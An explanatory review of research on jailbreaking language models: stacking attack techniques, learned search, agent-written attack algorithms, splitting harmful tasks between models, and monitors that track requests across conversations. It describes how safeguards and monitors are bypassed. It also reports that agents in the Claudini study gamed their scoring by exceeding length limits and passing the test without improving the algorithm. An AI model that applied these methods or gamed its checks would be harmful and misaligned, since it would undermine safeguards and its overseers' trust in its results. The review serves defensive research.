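The FAR.AI study by Timm and colleagues shows how quickly the possibilities grow. It lists 67 basic techniques, which make 2,211 pairs and 47,905 groups of three. Timm and colleagues sort the techniques by role. The list has 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, and 21 augmentations, which strengthen the prompt without carrying the request. It also has 17 transformations, which change the form of the content, and six follow-ups, which the attacker sends after the first reply. Each attack has one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. If every choice were compatible with every other, the number of possible attacks would be

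23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion

where 18 and 7 include the option of using none. Some choices can't go together, but hundreds of millions of valid combinations remain. One more augmentation would roughly double the total.

No developer can train a model against every combination of techniques. Training against each technique alone can fail to protect against combinations, even when that training works, because different techniques may defeat different safeguards. For example, if a system has an input filter and a model trained to refuse, one technique might hide the request from the filter while another makes the model more willing to answer.

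| Prompt | Gets past the filter | Model then complies | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Technique A | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Technique B | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| A and B together | 90% | 60% | 54% |

A tester who tried A and B separately would see success rates of 1.8% and 3% and might dismiss both. The example assumes that each technique keeps its full effect when the two are combined, but real techniques often don't.

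Defence is still possible when attackers can combine techniques in a huge number of ways, because a safeguard that recognises a harmful answer can block it whatever combination produced it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* finds that attackers who hide harmful intent by combining skills have inherent advantages in its theoretical model, but two of the four current models in FAR.AI's test resisted every combination.

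### Techniques that get in each other's way

Most pairs of techniques don't work better together. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple techniques to 520 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to three older models. A pair counted as a success only if both changes were still present in the final prompt and the pair had a higher attack success rate than either technique alone.

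Only a small fraction of pairs passed this test. Sometimes the second technique undid the first or produced a prompt whose structure no longer made sense. In other cases, one technique amplified another that had been ineffective alone. Whether a pair helped also depended heavily on the target model. With 396 comparisons (132 pairs against three models), a few of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

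Comparing a pair of techniques with each one alone shows whether the pair is stronger than its parts, but an attacker could also try the two techniques in separate prompts. Suppose technique A works on 10% of requests, technique B works on a different 10%, and the two together in one prompt work on 15%. The pair beats either technique alone, but sending A and B in separate prompts would work on 20%, with one extra call. A tester should compare against separate prompts before concluding that an attacker gains from putting both techniques in the same prompt.

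A technique can do worse than a plain request. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies in every reported category of harm except sexual content, where it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. That category had the highest rate of unsafe replies to plain requests, so jailbreaks had less room to raise it and may sometimes have obscured a request that would have worked unaltered. For violent crimes, the rate for plain requests was only 1.56%. With jailbreaks, the rate in every reported category was between about 15% and 23%.

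Timm and colleagues allowed only one transformation per attack to avoid such interference. Stacking several tends to produce prompts that the target can't read.

### FAR.AI's test of 1,500 combinations

Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and devised a few themselves. They usually rewrote published prompts rather than copying them, because providers patch exact wordings that circulate widely, but the underlying idea often still works when reworded.

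They built two pools of attacks from these techniques. Software drew the 1,000 combinations in the first pool at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One experienced red teamer wrote the 500 combinations in the second pool by hand, also spread evenly over the core strategies. The red teamer chose the other parts based on what had worked in the past and did not tailor the combinations to any particular model or domain.

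The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose content was dangerous even without stated intent, and half openly stated a harmful aim. Trying all 1,500 attacks with every request on four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages, treating each combination of attack, model and domain separately.

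1. The attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain to count as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage took 240,000 attempts. Like early abandonment in TurboFuzzLLM, it works because most candidates are bad and a few tries are enough to show it. If each try is independent, an attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, while one with a rate of 20% has about a 6% chance.

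The table shows how many attacks in each pool were universal in at least one domain.

| Target | Random pool (1,000) | Expert pool (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly an order of magnitude. The expert pool was half the size of the random pool, so the difference per attack is larger, about 12 times for Grok 4.5 and 26 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the random pool produced universal jailbreaks for these two models at an estimated cost of under $300 each.

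Part of the expert's large advantage comes from counting only attacks above a threshold. Suppose attack success rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the average is 50%, about 5% of attacks exceed a 75% threshold. If the average rises to 70%, about 37% do. A moderate improvement in the typical attack can therefore multiply the number of universal jailbreaks several times.

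The count of 385 universal jailbreaks overstates the number of separate weaknesses, just as a count of crashes can overstate the number of bugs in a program. The red teamer reused the same trusted techniques with different core strategies, so many of the attacks are closely related. Timm and colleagues discount near-duplicates when they estimate costs, but the counts in the table include them all.

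### What the expert added

The expert mainly used a small set of effective techniques. To see what each technique contributed, Timm and colleagues compared random attacks that included it with random attacks that did not. The five techniques that the expert favoured most relative to random search all raised the success rate. Random search wasted many attempts on five others, which were absent from the expert's pool and either made almost no difference or lowered the success rate.

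In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describes another part of the skill as common sense. An expert prefers to combine ideas that work in different ways rather than use the same idea twice. Gleave adds that small advantages build up. Three techniques that each increase effectiveness by 20% would together increase it by about 73% if their effects multiply.

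Expert attacks also worked in more domains. Most universal jailbreaks from the random pool worked in only one domain, while many more of the expert's worked in three or more. But both pools tended to succeed against the same combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains by average success rate, once for each pool, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. They conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found.

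That conclusion holds for domains, but the correlation is too coarse to show whether the two pools succeeded on the same requests within a domain, or for the same reasons. For an evaluator, a low-effort random search was useful for finding the domains where these two models were weak, but it gave a poor estimate of how weak they were. The count of 500 attacks also leaves out the time and testing it took the expert to gain experience.

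Biology was the exception for both weaker models, as random search found no universal jailbreaks there. The expert pool also found none in biology against Grok 4.5, although it had found ten against the earlier Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, it found at least as many universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3. A developer can evidently block these combinations in one domain while leaving others vulnerable.

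A separate filter may explain some of this. When Timm and colleagues sent requests with no jailbreak, both providers' systems rejected 81% to 100% of the biology requests before the model answered, but none of the requests about explosives or cyberattacks. A biology attack therefore probably had to get past both the filter and the model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had no universal jailbreak in chemistry, where OpenAI's system rejected under 3% of plain requests at that stage, so a filter of this kind isn't the only way to resist attacks.

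Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still have many undiscovered universal jailbreaks despite their zero results. If 0.3% of the more than 100 million valid combinations were universal jailbreaks, there would be more than 300,000 of them, and a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely, because the expert's choices did much better than random ones against the other models.

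All 1,500 attacks were also static, and Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, according to its announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

### Did the combinations beat single techniques?

Timm and colleagues did not report how each technique performs alone, so their results can't show how much combining them added. An appendix gives results for plain requests with no technique applied. Each model received each of the 360 requests ten times, and a request counted as answered if any of the ten replies passed the judge. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15, or about 4%. Universal jailbreaks succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests, so the successful combinations beat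 repeating the plain request, but a single core strategy might have done so too.

Each technique's measured contribution doesn't supply the missing information, because it is an average over attacks that also contain other techniques. Suppose half of all attacks include technique X and, independently, half include technique Y.

| Techniques in the prompt | Success if X and Y need each other | Success if X and Y cancel out |
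|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| X only | 0% | 40% |
| Y only | 0% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 0% |
| Measured contribution of X | 20 points | 0 points |

In the first case, X looks valuable but is useless alone. In the second, it works on 40% of requests by itself, even though it looks useless. A technique that adds a fixed amount to every attack could also have the same average contribution.

Gleave said in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that most of the techniques will not work on their own and that stacking them gets past the safeguards. His organisation runs such tests regularly, and his account fits the results of the study. He gave no figures, however, and "most" leaves open the possibility that a few techniques work well alone, in which case a combination has to outperform those few to show that stacking helps.

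The missing test of each technique alone would take relatively few attempts. Core strategies can run without additions, and most other techniques could be added to a plain request. Trying all 67 individually on the 40 first-stage requests, against four models, would take 10,720 attempts, less than 5% of the number used in the first stage. If the best single technique then succeeded far less often than the best combinations on new requests, the study would be strong evidence that combining weak techniques produces strong attacks. At present it is strong evidence that combinations of public techniques can defeat some current safeguards, but weaker evidence that combining them was necessary.

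### Learning which techniques to combine

An obvious improvement on random search is to record which combinations worked and use that record to choose later ones. In *h4rm3l*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) did this with attacks written as short programs made of basic text changes. Their system gives a language model some earlier programs as examples, asks it for new ones, tests those against the target and adds the better ones to the pool of examples. They credit Alexander Wei and others with showing in 2023 that combining attacks could raise success rates.

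Choosing the examples by their own past success, or by the success of their descendants, produced stronger attacks than choosing them at random. The system did much worse when Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the ready-made techniques with two general-purpose building blocks, even though those blocks could express the same attacks. Much of the system's strength therefore came from knowledge that people had already built into the techniques.

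The search produced 15,891 new attacks, and 2,656 of them had estimated success rates of 40% or more. Those estimates are rough because the search scored each attack on only five requests. An attack with a true success rate of 10% has about an 8% chance of succeeding on at least two of the five, which would give it an estimated rate of 40% or more. The best attacks on one model were rarely as effective against the others.

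Learning which techniques to combine adds little when almost any combination works. In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026), an attack that combines changes to text and images succeeded 94% of the time when it selected them at random, using 3.24 queries on average. A learned planner raised the success rate to 100% and needed fewer queries.

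There was much more room for improvement in the experiments in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They started from a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 670 million possible instructions for an attacker model, and pairing it with two gives more than eight trillion. An earlier system, WildTeaming, picks combinations at random. Zymet and colleagues added a small neural network that learns which ones to pick.

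On each trial, the software draws 500 random candidates. The network estimates each candidate's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a score at random from the resulting range. The attacker model uses the highest-scoring candidate to write a prompt. The target replies, a judge grades the reply, and the network updates its estimates. Candidates with uncertain estimates sometimes draw high scores, so the system keeps exploring.

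The network can learn from 10,000 trials in such a large space because it receives each request and tactic as a short list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, so one success also raises the estimates for related candidates. The network learned more slowly when Zymet and colleagues used a representation that was worse at grouping texts by meaning. It has only about 2,200 adjustable weights when it chooses one tactic.

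The tests covered a cautious version, which explores more, and an aggressive version, which concentrates on what has worked. The table shows the share of 10,000 attempts that succeeded against three open-weight models.

| Target | Random choice | Cautious version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

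These gains required little extra computation. A run took 70 to 120 GPU-hours, depending on the target, and the attacker model, the target and the judge used nearly all of it. The network used one of the seven or ten GPUs, and runs with random choice took about as long.

However, the success rates overstate what the network learned about combining techniques, because it also chose the requests and could raise its score by avoiding those the target always refused. Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version had about five times as many successes as random choice, but they covered only 1,052 different requests, compared with 864 for random choice. The cautious version had far fewer successes than the aggressive one but covered 1,321 different requests. Zymet and colleagues observe that the aggressive version narrowed its range of requests much more than its range of tactics, and suggest that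 the targets had stronger safeguards for some kinds of request than others.

A second experiment removes this problem by fixing the requests. Zymet and colleagues used 400 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and let the network choose only the tactic, with up to 150 attempts per request. The attack succeeded on every request against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The best competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 97.6% and 67.2% respectively, while PAIR and TAP were below 25% against Llama-3-70B.

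The methods in this comparison did not have equal budgets. The rivals' scores come from another paper, and the network had already trained on 10,000 trials against the same target, equivalent to 25 extra trials per benchmark request. Zymet and colleagues also did not report results for random choice under the same rules. In the first experiment, random choice succeeded on 8.8% of attempts against Llama-3-70B. If every request were equally easy and attempts were independent, 150 random attempts would almost never all fail. Real requests vary widely in difficulty, but repetition may still account for a large part of the 93.4%, and judge errors accumulated over 150 attempts may account for some of it.

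What the network learned transferred to other models. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded on 25.4% of attempts against Llama-3-70B without retraining, nearly three times the rate for random choice but well below the 45.0% it reached when trained on Llama-3-70B directly. When trained on Llama-3-70B, it did almost as well against Mistral-7B as when trained on Mistral-7B itself. Doumbouya and colleagues' finished attacks transferred poorly by comparison, perhaps because a rule for choosing combinations is more general than any one combination. The network may also have learned which requests are easy for many models.

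### Agents that recombine attack algorithms

Recombination can also work on the algorithms that write attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents built on language models wrote and tested new attack algorithms for use against models whose weights are available. The agents started with a library of more than 30 published methods and their results. They repeatedly proposed a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and read the score.

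The best resulting method succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests against an open-weight safety classifier, compared with 48% for the best published method. A second, independent run reached 75% with a different algorithm. Both figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the version that did best on those 40 requests in its run. Other methods that an agent had developed on unrelated models reached 100% in a prompt-injection test against a hardened model, compared with 82% for the best tuned published method.

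*Claudini* comes closer than the other studies here to a fair test of a combination against its parts. It automatically tuned 25 of the published methods, with 100 trials for each. An agent had 100 trials in total and beat the best tuned method by its sixth. By the end, its error score was about a tenth of theirs. More tuning of any one part would probably not have closed that gap. The comparison leaves out the computation the agent used to read results and write code.

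The agents made most of their progress by combining components of published methods and adjusting the settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. *Claudini* reports no fundamental algorithmic novelty, but suggests that an agent able to run smaller experiments might invent more.

Agents also exploited the scoring. After one agent stopped finding real improvements, it began trying different random starting points and exceeding the permitted attack length. Its score on the training request improved sharply, but its results on new requests did not. Within eight attempts, another agent found a way to pass the test without improving the algorithm, and the researchers told it to stop.

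To measure how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers replaced the library with a single published method and internet access. The best error score worsened from 0.12 to 2.12 for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, and from 1.06 to 6.03 for one using GPT-5.5. The Claude agent partly compensated by finding another published method online, while the GPT-5.5 agent mostly kept adjusting the one it had. Reports of such attacks should therefore state which earlier methods the agent received, as well as its model and computing budget.

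## Dividing a task between models

The attacks described so far all try to make a target do something its safeguards should prevent. Task decomposition can avoid the safeguards by splitting a harmful task into subtasks. The attacker gives the hard, harmless subtasks to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy, harmful ones to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. The capable model behaves as its developer intended, so there is no jailbreak to find or fix.

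### The threat model

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, describe this kind of attack formally. The attacker has a set of models, M, and a success test, r, which gives 1 if an output is what the attacker wanted and 0 if not. On each turn, the attacker looks at the transcript of all earlier models, prompts and outputs, then chooses a model and a prompt. If τ is the transcript before turn n, the attacker is a function

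a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

where xₙ is the next prompt and mₙ is the model that receives it. The attacker wins if the output passes the test, and loses after N turns without a success. If M contains only one model, this is the ordinary case of misusing a single model.

The definition means little unless the attacker's own abilities are limited. Someone who can already write the harmful output could ask any model to copy it, and that would count as a successful attack. Every model would then be open to misuse, and a combination would be no more dangerous than one model. Jones and colleagues say a limit is realistic when the attack runs automatically, so a person has to fix one strategy in advance, or when the models are better at the task than any person. Their experiments mostly concern automated attacks, so the results don't apply directly to a skilled person who could do the hard part without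 help.

### The vulnerable-code experiment

In the main experiment, the harmful task was to write a program that does a stated job but contains a particular security flaw. Jones and colleagues used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 examples. One of three Claude 3 models wrote the program without being told about the flaw, and a weaker open-weight model then edited it to add the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result did its job and contained the flaw.

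The experiment had two controls. In one, each model attempted the whole task from a single prompt. In the other, one model did both the writing and the editing, which tested whether any gain came from splitting the task or from using two models.

| Weaker model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, both steps | Editing Claude 3 Opus's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
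| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% in both controls because it nearly always refused, and Llama 2 70B never scored above about 3% alone. Together the two models reached 43% because their abilities were complementary. The second control shows that splitting the task was not enough without the stronger model.

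Mixtral gained much less, rising from 25% to 31%. That difference is less than two standard errors, so it may be chance, and with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku as its partner, Mixtral did slightly worse than it did alone. One reason is that splitting the task lowered Mixtral's success rate by nine points when it did both steps itself, probably because the second step was another chance to make a mistake. Starting from Opus's program instead of its own then added 15 points, for a net gain of six. Mistral 7B lost seven points by splitting the task and gained 33 from Opus's program. Both models were editing programs by Opus, so Mixtral was probably the worse editor.

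The pair also makes twice as many calls as the single prompt it is compared with. If attempts were independent, two tries by Mixtral alone would succeed on at most 44% of the examples, which is more than it achieved with Opus. The corresponding figure is 43% for Mistral 7B, but only 4% for Llama 2 70B. The true figures would be lower, because some examples are harder than others and the attacker would have to recognise which try had worked. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that Llama 2 70B and Opus are stronger together with the same number of calls, but it doesn't show this for Mixtral.

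GPT-4 graded the outputs because expert grading of all 12,000 would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the programs without a model's help. This adds some uncertainty, but no search was optimising outputs to pass GPT-4's grading. Grading errors could easily explain a difference of six points, but they are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

A similar experiment with image generators avoided the problem because the researchers graded the images by hand without knowing which method had produced each one. On three sets of requests for images that the stronger generator refuses to make, the combination succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, while the best single-model results were 4%, 2% and 12%.

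### When the weaker model divides the task

In the programming experiment, a person decided how to split the task. For tasks with no obvious split, Jones and colleagues had the weaker model propose three related but harmless tasks. The stronger model solved these, and the weaker model used the solutions as worked examples. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with examples from Opus, and Mistral 7B's rose from 2.3% to 5.4%. These gains are smaller than the best ones in the programming experiment, perhaps because a related example is less useful than a finished program that needs one change.

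They also tested political messages meant to lower a reader's opinion of a politician. Combining models improved the results by 5% when the message had one reader and by 33% when it had to work on two. GPT-4 simulated the readers, though, so the test is weak evidence of how well the messages would persuade real people.

Jones and colleagues conclude that success increases with the capability of both models. In the programming experiment, four of the five weaker models did best with Opus, the strongest partner, but the choice of partner often made little difference. Llama 2 70B reached 39.0% even with Haiku. The choice of weaker model mattered much more, though larger models didn't always do better, as Llama 2 7B outperformed the 13B version.

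### Tests with newer models

These models are now more than two years old. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that later models such as GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published. An attacker would have no reason to split a task that the strong model will do whole.

Their own benchmark therefore keeps a question only if safety-trained models refuse it, weak models get it wrong, and several strong models willing to answer it agree on the answer. About 1% of the candidate questions passed, leaving 50 in biology. They measure uplift, which is the attack's success rate minus the weak model's success rate when asked directly.

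GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and the best version of decomposition raised it to 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so refusing scored worse than guessing. The weak model, which scored near chance, is a fairer baseline, so the uplift is smaller than the rise from 1.3% suggests.

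Decomposition had no such advantage against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 64.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Decomposition raised this to 82.0%, but the best jailbreaks reached 88.7%. On a separate set of questions that the strong model was willing to answer, splitting them up lowered accuracy. The method seems to help by avoiding refusals rather than by giving the models more time to think.

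Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, isolated the strong model's contribution more carefully. They gave the whole task to a model running on their own computers, with its refusals removed, and let it consult GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 about parts of the task. For cybersecurity, they kept only tasks that the strong model could solve but refused when given an added safety instruction, and that the local model had failed three times with the same supporting software but no consultant.

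With GPT-5.5's help, Gemma-4-31B solved 8 of its 14 remaining tasks, while the smaller Gemma-4-12B solved only 2 of 21. On a harder test with real software projects, Gemma-4-31B solved 3 of 9, and Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model of similar size, solved none of 22. As with Mixtral, a strong model's help is useful only if the weaker model can apply it.

Some of these successes may be luck. A local model that solves a task on 20% of its tries has about a 51% chance of failing three times in a row. After those failures, it still has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three more tries without help. Running the local model alone again on the selected tasks would show how many it solves by chance. The refusals were also partly artificial, because without the added instruction, the strong models solved these tasks when asked directly, even with their providers' safeguards in place. The experiment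 shows that a refusal policy may fail to protect a capability, but an attacker would not currently need to split these particular tasks.

Russinovich and colleagues also tested requests related to a hypothetical biological attack, with a language model scoring the answers out of 100. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the supporting software and instructions, and 83.1 when it could also consult a strong model. The software and instructions accounted for about 13 of the 21 points gained, but an evaluator who compared only the first and last scores would have credited the strong model with the whole gain.

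A single model can also complete a harmful task without recognising it if the task is split into subtasks. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents (models that can operate software) on 253 harmful tasks. They presented each task either whole or as a series of subtasks, and erased the agent's conversation history after each subtask. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, these agents refused at least one subtask in only 5.5% to 16.6% of cases, and their success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%.

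A weak model with its refusals removed attempted all 253 tasks and completed none. When the split attacks failed, the cause was usually an agent mistake rather than a refusal. But some subtasks concealed a harmful step instead of separating out a harmless one, so part of this result is closer to an ordinary jailbreak.

### What harmless answers give away

An attack success rate based on harmful answers misses decomposition, because each answer from the strong model may be harmless. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much the answers teach the attacker. They use multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. If p₀ is the probability that the attacker's model gives to the correct answer before the attack, and p₁ is the probability afterwards, the leakage is

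p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, because both multiply the probability by nine. Multiplying it by p₁ gives about 0.02 for the small rise and 1.98 for the large one. If the attacker learns nothing new, p₁ equals p₀ and the leakage is zero, even if the strong model's answers look dangerous.

Glukhov and colleagues compared decomposition with PAIR, an attack that repeatedly refines a single prompt. With Mistral-7B as the attacker model, average leakage per biology question was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR. Decomposition also triggered the safety filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. In chemistry, the difference in leakage with this attacker model was small enough to be due to chance.

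Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that limits leakage by randomly withholding some answers. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 1 unit, and the provider wants to allow no more than 1 unit in total over 20 answers. If the leaks simply add up, each answer may leak only 0.05 units on average, so the provider can answer only 5% of the time. An honest user with the same question would also get an answer only 5% of the time. They prove more generally that any defence that limits what an attacker can learn also limits what honest users can learn, to the extent that they want the same information.

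### Could a textbook do the same?

If the strong model's part of the task is harmless, an attacker might get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or a freely available model. The strong model would then add little risk, even if the attacker used it in a successful attack. Researchers call the risk a model adds its marginal risk.

Older tests provide good evidence for this objection. Brown and colleagues (2025) found that web searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough to solve most existing safety tasks. One of their examples of real misuse is also weak evidence of added risk. A man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT questions that a search engine could have answered, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

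The newer experiments partly answer the objection by using tasks that the weaker model fails alone. This shows that the weaker model didn't already know enough, but a search engine might have helped it just as much as the strong model did. A better control would replace the strong model with a search engine. This control matters most for factual questions, like the 50 in biology. It matters less when the strong model has to write a program or work out a calculation for a specific problem, because a textbook can explain the method but the attacker would still have to apply it.

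An attacker could also replace the strong model with a better open-weight one. Better open-weight models need less help, but they may also make better use of it. In tests by Russinovich and colleagues, the larger Gemma model needed GPT-5.5's help on fewer tasks than the smaller one did, but it solved eight of them with that help, while the smaller one solved two. GPT-5.5 therefore added more to the larger model in these tests, though that could reverse once open-weight models can do nearly everything themselves. Even then, the 2025 benchmark paper argues, a provider's faster hardware and better tools could be useful to an attacker.

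The objection seems right for isolated facts but much weaker for skilled work on a specific problem. Its strength also depends on the attacker, because a strong model may only save an expert time but may let a novice do something they otherwise couldn't.

### Monitoring across requests

In a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions, which a monitor that judges each request alone would have little chance of doing.

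The simplest improvement is to have the monitor read the whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that most monitors caught 78% to 96% of split-up harmful tasks while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. However, the best monitor gave its first warning between the agent's first harmful action and the completion of the task only about half the time, mostly because warnings came too early. An early warning can still stop an attack, but it also interrupts people before they have done anything harmful. These results may not carry over fully to real use, because one language model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated their tools.

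A provider can also check a user's separate conversations together. The 2025 benchmark paper tested a monitor that stores each user's most suspicious requests and evaluates them as a group. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this raised the score of a monitor based on Llama-3-70B from 0.71 to 0.86. The method worked less well when harmful requests were a small share of what the user sent, and it can't connect requests from different accounts.

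Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar requests across accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. To test it, they had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, supervise stronger GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only part of a cybersecurity task. The supervisor solved none of a set of hard tasks alone, but 37% to 40% of them with the agents. The surrounding software also changed, so the stronger agents may not explain all of the improvement.

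The test mixed these attacks with 100 times as many harmless conversations. The new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused requests in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false alarm rate caught 55%. The improvement is useful, but false alarms would still be a problem, because 1.47% of the 27,200 harmless conversations is about 400, more than the 272 harmful conversations in the test. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in real traffic, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. The new monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. It also caught some ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar prompts in different sessions.

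*TwinGate* (2026) describes a monitor for traffic that a provider can't trace to particular users, and reports better results than three existing defences. One of those, which checks a window of recent requests, flagged more than 10% of harmless traffic. There may be a limit to what any such monitor can do. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that none of ten policies could stop attackers with unlinkable identities while keeping false alarms acceptably low.

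## Can search make up for a weaker attacker model?

When researchers split a harmful task between two models, the strong model's help was useful only if the weaker one could apply it. Search may have a similar limit. If an attacker model can neither write a prompt that works nor improve one after reading the target's reply, the search has no useful prompts to keep. The attacker model's ability might then matter more than the search, and attacks built from weak models would be less of a threat than the results so far suggest.

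### Attack success and the capability gap

The best evidence for this objection comes from Panfilov and colleagues, whose judge-swapping experiment was a small part of their study. They tested more than 600 pairings of an attacker model with a target. The attackers were 22 open-weight models whose safety training the researchers had removed, so that refusals to take part would not affect the results. The 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

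Besides PAIR and TAP, the study used Crescendo, which approaches the harmful request over several turns of conversation, and PAP, which rewords the request persuasively without using feedback. Each of the four attacks made about 25 attempts at each of 50 requests, and a separate judge graded every reply.

Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell fastest once the target scored higher than the attacker.

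They define the capability gap as

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here a and t are the attacker's and target's test scores, written as fractions. The gap is positive when the attacker scores higher. The logit gives more weight to differences near the top and bottom of the scale, so raising a score from 89% to 99% adds about 2.5 to its logit, while raising it from 20% to 30% adds only about 0.5.

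For each target, they then fitted a straight line relating the gap to the logit of the attack success rate, which they counted by request:

logit(success rate) = k · gap + b

The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which give the predictions in this table.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
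|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.98 | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 40% | 80% | −1.79 | 2% |

At the widest gaps, below −3.5, success never exceeded 20%, but few realistic attackers are so far behind. Against a target that scores 86%, an attacker at a gap of −3.5 would score about 16%, close to the 11% expected from random guessing. The best attacker in the study scored 62%. On the median curve, its success rate against the same target would be about 4%, although individual targets differ.

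General ability is only a rough guide to how well a model resists attack. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models refused too readily, turning down even some harmless requests, and that Llama-3-8B had probably trained on attacks. A developer can therefore make a model harder to break without making it more capable.

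The attackers' scores are also an imperfect measure of their skill at writing jailbreaks. An attempt counted as a failure if the attacker model didn't put its prompt in the required format. Weak models may have done worse partly because of such mistakes, which better software could catch. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social science parts of the test than with scores on the natural science and mathematics parts. This may mean persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, but the evidence is weak because good models do well on nearly every part of the test.

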